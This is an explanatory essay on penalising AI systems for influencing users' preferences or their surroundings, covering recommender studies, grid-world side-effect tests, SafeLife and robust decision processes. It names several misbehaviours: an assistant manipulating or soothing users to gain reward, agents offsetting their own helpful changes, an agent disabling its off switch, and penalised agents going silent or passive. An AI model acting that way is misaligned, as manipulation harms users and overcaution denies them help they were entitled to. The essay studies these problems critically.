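# What users lose when AI assistants avoid influencing their preferences

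## Why avoiding influence can conflict with being useful

AI systems can change what people want over time. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, songs or articles in a feed, affects users' tastes through what it shows them. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can do this more directly by explaining, suggesting and arguing. Some researchers and developers have tried to limit these effects by penalizing systems during training for changing users' preferences, and others by giving them written instructions to leave users' opinions alone. Either approach can make a system less useful, because recommendations, advice and teaching work partly by changing what people want.

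Suppose a schoolteacher who is thinking of retraining as a nurse asks an assistant whether to do it. The assistant could decline to answer. It could neutrally list the usual considerations, such as pay, hours and the cost of the course. Or it could ask about the teacher's savings and reasons for leaving, then make a reasoned recommendation, such as keeping the job for now and spending a few days on a hospital ward first. Declining probably affects the teacher's wishes least. The list may shift them a little if it includes something the teacher had overlooked. The recommendation is the only reply that answers the question, but it may well change the teacher's wishes, so a designer who cared only about avoiding influence would like it least.

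Requests like the teacher's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a large random sample of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and found that in roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. That figure excludes requests for objective information. Of these "Should I…?" questions, 26% were about work and careers.

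A neutral list is a noncommittal answer, which lists considerations or validates the user's feelings without recommending anything. *Beacon* (2025), a paper on sycophancy (language models' tendency to agree with users and please them), includes a prompt instructing an AI evaluator to penalise such replies and prefer direct, actionable advice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses the term "directive" for answers at the other extreme, which tell the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. In that study's 20 choice scenarios, no more than 3% of answers were directive when the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral. The other answers could still include recommendations, because a recommendation that explains the trade-off does not count as directive.

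### Why designers want to limit influence

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content that suits them, or a strong taste for one kind of material may bring more clicks than a mild interest in several. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can therefore increase it by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal the problem, because they would look fine even if the system completely overwrote a user's preferences, as long as the user kept clicking.

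*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant earns the most reward by soothing her, and she ends up content with the diet she had wanted to avoid. With the schoolteacher considering nursing, an assistant trained the same way might earn the most reward by making the present job seem good enough, regardless of what nursing had to offer.

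To remove this gain, designers add a penalty that reduces the system's reward in proportion to how far the user's preferences move from a course the designers trust. If the penalty is larger than anything the system could earn from a user who is easier to satisfy, training stops favouring the manipulation.

Other designers rely on instructions. OpenAI's first published specification for its models, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. Evaluations can also discourage influence. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support users' control over their own lives. Its scoring rubric deducts eight points when an assistant makes an important decision for the user or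 strongly pushes one choice, and two when it fails to mention that the decision is the user's. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or doubted that the system would be impartial.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats the least influential reply as automatically the best one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that Claude should speak frankly and give a personal opinion where one is relevant. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance between avoiding "steering users with an agenda" and offering critical feedback.

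### What counts as influence

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or likes while using a system. Preference dynamics are how a user's preferences change in response to what they see or hear. Designers cannot observe these dynamics in real people, so they have to estimate them, for example from records of what users saw and chose.

Influence means any difference between how preferences evolve with the system and how they would have evolved without it. Influence and preference shift can each occur without the other. The schoolteacher may grow tired of teaching for reasons unrelated to the assistant, which is a shift without influence. A teacher who was about to resign may stay because the assistant was reassuring, which is influence even though the preference for teaching never changed.

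Carroll and colleagues define influence formally by comparing a system with an inaction policy, which always does nothing and represents what would have happened without the system. They admit that doing nothing is hard to define in practice. If a user asks a question and gets no reply, the silence may itself have an effect. A penalty on influence also needs a baseline for measuring change, which might be the user's initial preferences or the outcome of inaction. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues used both initial preferences and the shifts that occur when a recommender shows random content. They called initial preferences a very crude choice, since people change their minds all the time and nobody wants a system that works to keep them as they were.

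In its simplest form, the penalised system maximises R − λD, where R is the reward for the task, D is the distance from the baseline, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Impact penalties, which researchers designed to stop agents from disturbing their surroundings, have the same form. To see how λ affects the career question, suppose the recommendation is worth 5 to the teacher and moves their preferences by 4, the neutral list is worth 2 and moves them by 1, and silence is worth nothing and doesn't move them.

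| Penalty weight λ | Recommendation | Neutral list | Silence | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | Recommendation |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | Neutral list |
| 3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | Silence |

The formula doesn't account for whether the recommendation was honest or the teacher was glad of it. Designers can reduce this problem by listing some safe shifts in advance, meaning changes they have decided not to penalise. But Carroll and colleagues concede that any such list will probably be incomplete and that the penalty will apply to some harmless behaviour.

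Avoiding influence on a user's preferences assumes that the user already has them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people often form their preferences when asked. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when the description gave the chance of survival rather than the chance of death, although the odds were identical. The order and wording of a list of pros and cons may also affect what a user prefers, so the list may be less neutral than it looks. If a teacher asking for advice has no settled preference yet, it is unclear what leaving their preferences alone would mean.

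### Four kinds of help

Supplying facts is the kind of help that depends least on changing the user. If the teacher asks what newly qualified nurses earn, the answer is useful whether or not it changes what the teacher wants. The answer could still count as influence under a strict definition, because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in the state of mind that a system can influence.

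Recommending a film or an evening course usually starts from a taste the user already has. A good match satisfies that taste straight away. The user's tastes may also change as they try new things, but the recommendation can be useful even if they don't.

Much of the value of advice on a decision comes from the chance that it changes what the person does. If the teacher would do the same thing whatever the assistant said, the advice might be comforting but could not improve the choice. A rule that stops the assistant from swaying the teacher prevents the harm bad advice could do, but it also removes most of the benefit of good advice.

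When a user asks to be persuaded, the assistant can only help by changing their preferences. A smoker who wants help quitting is asking the assistant to weaken one of their desires, so a penalty for moving them away from their present desires would grow as the help succeeded. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants at one level and longer-term commitments and values at others. The smoker's craving and their wish to be rid of it belong to different layers, so weakening the craving can satisfy the wish. They also note that public health already treats the preferences behind smoking as legitimate targets for intervention. For AI, they propose limiting influence to changes that people would endorse on reflection and that the system brings about without manipulation.

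The purpose of tutoring or therapy is often to change the person who receives it. Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main value may be beneficial influence. They describe Charlie, who begins therapy with a chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that evaluates every session by Charlie's initial preferences, which seems the most respectful standard, would likely encourage the patterns that therapy should change, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

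A request for persuasion does not make every method acceptable. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that a process that bypasses reasoning or consent is ethically problematic even when its goal is desirable. The smoker has asked for encouragement and perhaps some pressure, but not for invented statistics about lung cancer.

### Three measures of the cost

There are three ways to measure what users lose when a system's influence is limited. The first is lost engagement, the fall in the value of the content users choose, judged by their preferences when they choose it. This suits recommenders, where clicks are easy to count. The second is worse decisions, which requires a standard for a good decision. The third is lower satisfaction, which researchers usually measure by asking people. These measures can disagree. The schoolteacher might be pleased with a warm, noncommittal answer and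 still choose no better than before.

Engagement is not the same as welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, because the system may have shaped the preferences it now satisfies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about repeated choices, which may reflect what a person wanted all along, what earlier exposure taught them to want, or both. The same applies to AI assistants, since a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

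People can feel better using an AI without gaining lasting benefits. In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better in the moment with AI that sought a relationship with them than with AI that avoided one, but their emotional and social health showed no discernible gain. Ratings are also a poor guide to how AI affects decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations did not differ between the two. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found roughly the reverse, that personalisation increased the AI's influence on people's decisions without detectably changing how they rated it, though those whose personal context the AI used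 reported feeling more influenced.

People can follow advice without benefiting from it, so their decisions are an imperfect measure of their welfare. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being over people who had chatted about hobbies. The follow-up came after two to three weeks, which is too soon to judge a change of career.

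A longer trial would not resolve the problem in Alice's case. Her earlier and later selves disagree about whether her life went well, so anyone measuring her welfare has to choose whose judgment to use. The schoolteacher who becomes a nurse will likewise judge the move by a nurse's preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate what welfare means for a person whose preferences change.

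### What each kind of evidence can show

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in some settings, doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour. Their deliberately tiny examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how often a real assistant would encounter them.

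Simulations can estimate how much usefulness users lose, but only for the users that the researchers have assumed. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee their results would carry over to real people, and that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. An estimate from such a simulation depends on the chosen setting as well as on the penalty for influence.

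Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to conditions, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the conversations. This applies only to the replies they tested. Comparing advice with talk about hobbies does not show how a noncommittal answer would have affected participants.

Observing deployed assistants shows how often they behave in a certain way, but seldom why. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found that language models recommend "communication" where users of a relationship-advice forum recommend leaving. The models' answers would look much the same whether they came from a rule against influence, a fear of liability, or the tastes of the people who rated answers during training. The effects on users are also hard to observe. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person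 would have asked instead.

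## Grid-world tests of impact penalties, and why doing nothing can score best

Impact penalties began as a safety measure for robots and simulated agents, several years before researchers applied them to people's preferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer could penalise broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every possible accident. The paper therefore suggests penalising change to the environment in general.

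Most of the early tests took place in grid worlds, simulated boards of squares on which an agent moves, pushes objects and earns rewards. They date mainly from 2018 to 2020. Their agents learned by trial and error and were far simpler than the language models behind current assistants. The tests measured how much of its task an agent gives up when it is penalized for changing its surroundings, and none of them involved people or preferences.

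### Why doing nothing costs nothing

A penalised agent chooses the action with the highest R − λD. Under an inaction baseline, D compares the result of acting with the result of doing nothing. If the agent does nothing, the two results are identical and the penalty is zero. Any other action a scores higher than inaction only if

λ < (R(a) − R(inaction)) / D(a).

The right-hand side is the reward an action adds per unit of change it causes. Doing nothing scores best once λ exceeds the largest of these ratios among the available actions. For the schoolteacher in the earlier example, the ratio is 5/4 = 1.25 for the recommendation and 2/1 = 2 for the neutral list, so silence scores best at any weight above 2. Between 1.25 and 2, only the list scores better than silence, because it causes so little change, although it is worth less than half as much to the teacher as the recommendation. A worst-case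 penalty, which assumes the largest plausible influence, increases D and so lowers the weight above which silence scores best.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this result. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and every action except the baseline carries some penalty, there is a finite λ beyond which the agent always chooses the baseline. They treat this as a safety guarantee because they assume the baseline does no harm. The same result means that a heavy enough penalty will keep someone who needs an answer from getting one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. An agent that matches the baseline perfectly can therefore still be useless.

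### Choosing the baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid worlds to show how each baseline can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. A starting-state baseline measures change from the initial state. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore it, so the agent is penalized for a change it did not cause. Under two of the three measures of change in the experiment, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. Using initial preferences as a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues called crude, has the same fault.

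An inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem in a second world, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. An assistant with the same penalty could gain by helping a smoker quit, collecting its reward and then reviving the craving.

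*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Every version of the penalty with this baseline performed well in the sushi and vase worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the baseline, partly because it ensures that inaction incurs no penalty.

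However, comparing a single step misses delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just placed on the belt is still intact a moment later. Researchers therefore simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent passive from then on in both cases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that this ignores what the agent would do next. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized for the vase that the wind would then knock over, even if it was about to close the door behind it. Similarly, an assistant that mentioned the low pay of trainee nurses would be penalized for the teacher's alarm, even if its next sentence was going to explain how to get a bursary.

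### Measuring the change

A penalty also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. The simplest is whether the agent can still return to it, but this treats all irreversible changes alike, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem with a box that blocks the agent's way. The shortest route jams the box in a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can move it again. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route.

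Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possibilities an action closes off. For every state s of the board, it compares how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline and from where things now stand, then averages the losses:

D = average over s of max(reach from baseline − reach from current state, 0).

Reach runs from 0, for a state the agent can never get to, up to 1. Once a box is stuck in the corner, the agent can't get to any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty for jamming it there is much larger than for pushing it aside. With this measure, the agent took the longer route.

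Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(inaction)|.

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that wrecks a machine. The damage makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the robot's designers will later realise they should have given it. In their grid worlds, which included a crate the agent could jam in a corner, five random goals were enough to make the agent behave carefully.

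In the same experiments, the penalty could also stop the agent from finishing its task. Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, to keep λ comparable between situations. Reaching the goal square earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, which made the net reward 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

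Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility penalises gains as well. Gains are included because an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch, which increases what it can achieve and so incurs no penalty if only losses count. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour under several penalties that counted only losses, but they warned that penalising gains can also impede desirable change. Much of education consists of such gains, so an assistant that taught the schoolteacher enough chemistry to apply for a nursing course would be penalised for making a new career possible.

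### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a penalty on larger and less predictable boards in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their environment builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, then heads for an exit. Nearby green patterns don't affect its points, but the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them. Some boards also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. In a separate navigation task, the agent only has to reach the exit, but fragile green patterns and sturdy yellow ones lie in its way.

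Under a deliberately simple penalty, the agent lost λ for each cell that differed from its starting value, apart from its own cell and its goals. Wainwright and Eckersley chose a starting-state baseline partly because the agent would not need to simulate the board, but they expected it to work badly where the board changed by itself. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Disturbance of green patterns |
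|---|---|---|---|
| Building, static board | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2.0 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Removal, static board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Building, with spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Removal, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Navigation (levels finished) | 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
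| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

The penalty almost always lowered performance. On static boards, a moderate penalty brought some benefit, and Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good compromise. Results were much worse on boards with spawners. At λ = 1.5, the removal agent disturbed almost nothing but also removed almost nothing. Judged by side effects alone, it would look like the best agent in the table. At λ = 0.5, which the table omits, the agent behaved much like the one that took away the sushi. It destroyed newly spawned yellow cells to keep the board close to its starting state, and the disturbance of yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91.

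In the navigation task, even mild penalties nearly stopped the agent from finding the exit, and they didn't make it any safer. The agent still damaged green patterns, and disturbance was slightly higher with the penalty, although the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The agent's design may be partly responsible. It had no memory and easily got caught in loops, so the task was hard for it even without a penalty. The baseline probably contributed too, by penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

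A better penalty did much better in the same environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which they generated by training a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number. They compared this agent with one that had learned by the same algorithm without a penalty. When building on boards with spawners, the penalised agent earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. An agent with a penalty like the original SafeLife one usually earned nothing at all on those boards. Results on static boards were more mixed:

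- On easy building levels, the attainable-utility agent earned more than the unpenalised one and caused 28% of its side effects.
- On easy removal levels, it earned about the same and caused three-quarters of the side effects.
- On building levels with more green cells to avoid, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less.

In a separate comparison of settings, the default version earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty had helped the agents learn. It could raise their task reward only because they did not already perform the task perfectly. The agents were tested on the same boards they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of boards grew. Turner and colleagues tried four tasks, which did not include the navigation task. As they increased the penalty weight, the agent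 grew more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### When the surroundings react to everything

Lindner and colleagues explain why, in some environments, no value of λ may work. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving, that an agent needs for most tasks from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If the environment reacts strongly only to atypical actions, a penalty can discourage them without hindering ordinary work. But if it reacts strongly to typical actions, everything the agent does leads to a very different future from inaction and incurs a large penalty. In a chaotic system, for example, walking around may change the weather, and a penalty based only on the size of the change may not distinguish a harmless shift in the clouds from a hurricane. The agent then does nothing if λ is high and may cause harm if λ is low.

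Their example is an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and raising λ eventually closes the plant without ever making the harmless reaction more attractive. A common way to set λ is to start high and reduce it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The problem gets worse with more capable agents, because they predict more of the consequences of their actions and are penalised for more of them.

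Lindner and colleagues discuss several remedies. One is to describe the world more coarsely, so that a system forecasting sales tracks total demand and ignores individual customers. But chaotic effects can show up in coarse descriptions too, and an advanced system might adopt a finer description to improve its predictions. Another remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. If many outside disturbances could have changed the weather anyway, the agent's steps may barely alter the odds of rain. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that had yet done this.

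Designers could also specify which effects are good, bad or neutral. This would deal with the chemical plant, but it brings back much of the work that impact penalties were supposed to avoid, namely listing harms. Finally, an agent could ask a person for guidance when it predicts a large impact. It would then not automatically default to doing nothing, provided that someone who can judge the answer is available.

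### Tests with language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly taken other approaches to side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a field that mostly tests models for risky actions or blocks those actions while the model runs. *HarvestBench* (2026), for instance, measures whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, but doesn't train them to do so. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) study agents that do each other favours without the required review, and note that confining each agent to its own task would also prevent harmless help.

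Overman and Bayati tested an impact penalty using text adventure games in which human annotators had labelled the unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model rated it on criteria such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between these ratings and those of a cautious baseline action. The method increased λ after an avoidable violation and otherwise reduced it, targeting a violation rate that the designer had chosen.

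In one game, the unpenalised agent scored 54.0 on average and committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of its steps. With a target violation rate of 15%, the agent scored 55.5 and its violation rate fell to 12.7%. With a target of 5%, its violation rate fell to 6.2%, but it scored 39.5, about a quarter less than the unpenalised agent. Scores varied considerably over the ten runs, so the small gain at the 15% target means little. Overman and Bayati suggest that moderate caution didn't lower the score because ethical choices in this game often led to high rewards. The penalty reduced unethical actions, not influence on anyone's preferences, so the experiment does not measure what would be lost by avoiding such influence.

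### How far the comparison with users holds

Users resemble the reactive environments that Lindner and colleagues describe. An assistant acts mostly by talking, and almost anything it says may change what a user believes, feels or wants. Penalizing all such changes would penalize ordinary replies as well as manipulative ones. It would also repeat the mistake in the chemical plant example if the penalty measured how much preferences changed but not whether the user was better off.

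The remedies only partly carry over. A coarse description could leave out passing interests and include only major commitments, such as choice of career. The assistant could then chat about films without penalty, but advising the schoolteacher would still be penalized, because that advice is meant to affect a major commitment. Asking the teacher which changes would be welcome seems more promising, although the question might suggest changes the teacher hadn't considered.

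The encouraging results for attainable utility are harder to apply to assistants. In SafeLife, an agent could usually build its patterns without touching the green ones, so a well-designed penalty could reduce damage with little effect on the task. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase on the way across a room, which the agent can avoid, with breaking eggs for an omelette, which it can't. Advice and requested persuasion are more like making the omelette. A penalized agent will provide them only if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty or the intended change is exempt.

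The comparison is weakest on what it means to do nothing. In a grid world, inaction is one of the available moves, and a simulator can compute its consequences. Even for machines in the physical world, doing nothing may cause harm. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

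A conversation has no obvious equivalent of standing still, since silence can affect the user too. The schoolteacher may take it for disapproval, and an evasive answer may sound like a polite warning. If either were the baseline, the impact penalty would ignore its effects, however harmful, and would lower the assistant's score for encouraging the teacher instead.

Designers therefore have to choose a default reply. Overman and Bayati also had to choose a default, because their games offered no option to do nothing, and they used the action with the fewest ethical violations. An agent that always took this action still scored 35.0, about two-thirds of the unpenalised score, so a cautious default can still be of some use. A heavy penalty pushes a system towards whichever default its designers chose. It would make an assistant passive if the default were silence or a neutral list, but it would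 favour a frank recommendation if that were the default.

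## Formal results on worst-case penalties and influence-free objectives

A penalty on influence also depends on how the designer models the user. Several models may fit the same records of a user's choices but predict very different shifts in the user's preferences. A cautious designer might therefore base the penalty on the largest shift that any plausible model predicts. This worst-case penalty can make a system passive even when nearly all the evidence suggests that its advice would barely change the user's preferences.

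### How one model can decide the reply

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The schoolteacher asks about nursing again. Silence is worth 0 to the teacher, a neutral list 2 and a recommendation 6. Under model A, the teacher's wishes are fairly settled, and these replies would shift the teacher's preferences by 0, 0.2 and 1. Under model B, the teacher is easily swayed, and the shifts would be 0, 1 and 5. The designer considers A 90% likely and B 10% likely.

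An average penalty weights the shifts by these probabilities. The average shift is 0.28 for the list and 1.4 for the recommendation, so the list scores 2 − 0.28λ and the recommendation 6 − 1.4λ. The recommendation scores higher than the list until λ reaches about 3.6. A worst-case penalty takes both shifts from model B, which makes the scores 2 − λ and 6 − 5λ. The best option is then the recommendation when λ is below 1, the list when λ is between 1 and 2, and silence when λ is above 2.

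Suppose a colleague proposes model C, in which the teacher would abandon almost any plan at a hint, with shifts of 0, 4 and 12. Nobody finds the model convincing, but it is consistent with the records. If the designer includes it in the worst-case penalty, the recommendation scores highest only below λ = 0.5, and silence scores highest at every weight above that. With an average penalty, adding C at a probability of 1% makes little difference.

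| Penalty | Recommendation best | Neutral list best | Silence best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | λ below 3.6 | 3.6 to 7.1 | above 7.1 |
| Average, with C at 1% | below 3.4 | 3.4 to 6.3 | above 6.3 |
| Worst of A and B | below 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| Worst of A, B and C | below 0.5 | never | above 0.5 |

The worst-case calculation does not use the probability of model C. The result depends only on which models the designer includes, so the least plausible model on the list can determine what the assistant does. Adding a model can only push the system towards silence or leave it where it was, because the largest predicted shift stays at zero for silence and can only rise or stay the same for every other reply.

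The worst-case penalty may still be justified if A and B describe two kinds of user instead of two guesses about one teacher. An average penalty would then let the assistant shift a vulnerable tenth of its users by 5 because everyone else shifts by only 1. But if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, it can treat them differently. At λ = 1.5, the recommendation scores best for users like A and the list scores best for users like B, whereas a worst-case penalty applied to everyone would give them all the list. Asking the teacher a question or two before answering might therefore help more than adjusting λ.

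### Conservatism in robust decision processes

Researchers in planning and machine learning have studied a similar problem for years, usually starting from a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer doesn't know these probabilities exactly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes how the designer collects every set of probabilities that is plausible given the data into an uncertainty set. The designer then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest worst-case return over that set, as if an opponent were choosing the probabilities.

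The resulting policies can be too cautious to use. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) describes the solutions from existing methods as "impractically conservative". Russel and Petrik's alternative uses prior knowledge about which probabilities are likely and optimises the size and position of the uncertainty set. They also drop the usual requirement that the set be a confidence interval, meaning one that contains the true probabilities with a stated level of confidence. The designer needs a reliable lower limit on the policy's performance, and a smaller set can provide one. They report less conservative policies with the same worst-case guarantees.

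A policy's worst-case return also depends on the structure of the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume the set splits into separate parts for different states. The opponent can then choose the worst probabilities in each state, even if they would be unlikely to occur together. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared a set of this kind with one in which a few shared factors linked the errors. In one comparison, the same policy had a worst-case return of 85.46 with separate errors and 90.04 with linked ones. A policy designed for separate errors raised the worst-case return with those errors only to 86.62.

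For an assistant, separate errors would mean assuming that a user is as suggestible as possible about every subject and in every mood. Perhaps no such person exists. A model that linked these traits could exclude this combination but keep users who are suggestible about one subject. A designer might also set a minimum probability for including a model. With a cut-off of 5%, the worst-case penalty in the teacher's case would include B but not C, and the recommendation would again be chosen up to λ = 1. But the penalty would then not protect a teacher who really was like C.

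None of these papers measured influence on people, and the comparison with a worst-case influence penalty is imperfect. In a robust decision process, doing nothing also has a worst case, such as when a machine that nobody repairs breaks down. But an influence penalty is zero for silence under every model, so uncertainty can only count against speaking. A designer could correct this by being equally pessimistic about what happens to a teacher who gets no answer.

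### When the user's preferences are part of the problem

The teacher example gave each reply a fixed value, but someone who has become a nurse may value the recommendation differently from someone who is still teaching. To represent this, Carroll and colleagues introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process in their 2024 paper. Alongside the state of the world s, it includes the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action a can change both the world and the person, according to a transition rule

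T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability of each new pair of states. The same action in the same situation may be worth 10 to one version of the person and −100 to another.

The process also gives influence an exact definition. Over H steps, a policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction).

Each side gives the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states. Influence includes side effects and very small changes as well as deliberate persuasion. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

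How restrictive this is depends on what θ contains. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief, or no longer wanting breakfast after eating it, should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function. But they point out that current methods of learning preferences from behaviour tend to mix such changes with changes in the reward function. A designer who leaves beliefs out of θ needs another safeguard against deception, such as judging outcomes by what the person would think of them with accurate beliefs.

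### Eight objectives

When different versions of a person disagree about which policy is best, the designer has to decide whose judgment to use. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide and worked out the optimal policy for each in several small examples. In one, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but never pursues it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

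| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Policy for Bob | Policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Show conspiracies | Encourage poetry |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
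| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, if preferences evolve exactly as under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer has chosen | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, each comparing the policy with inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

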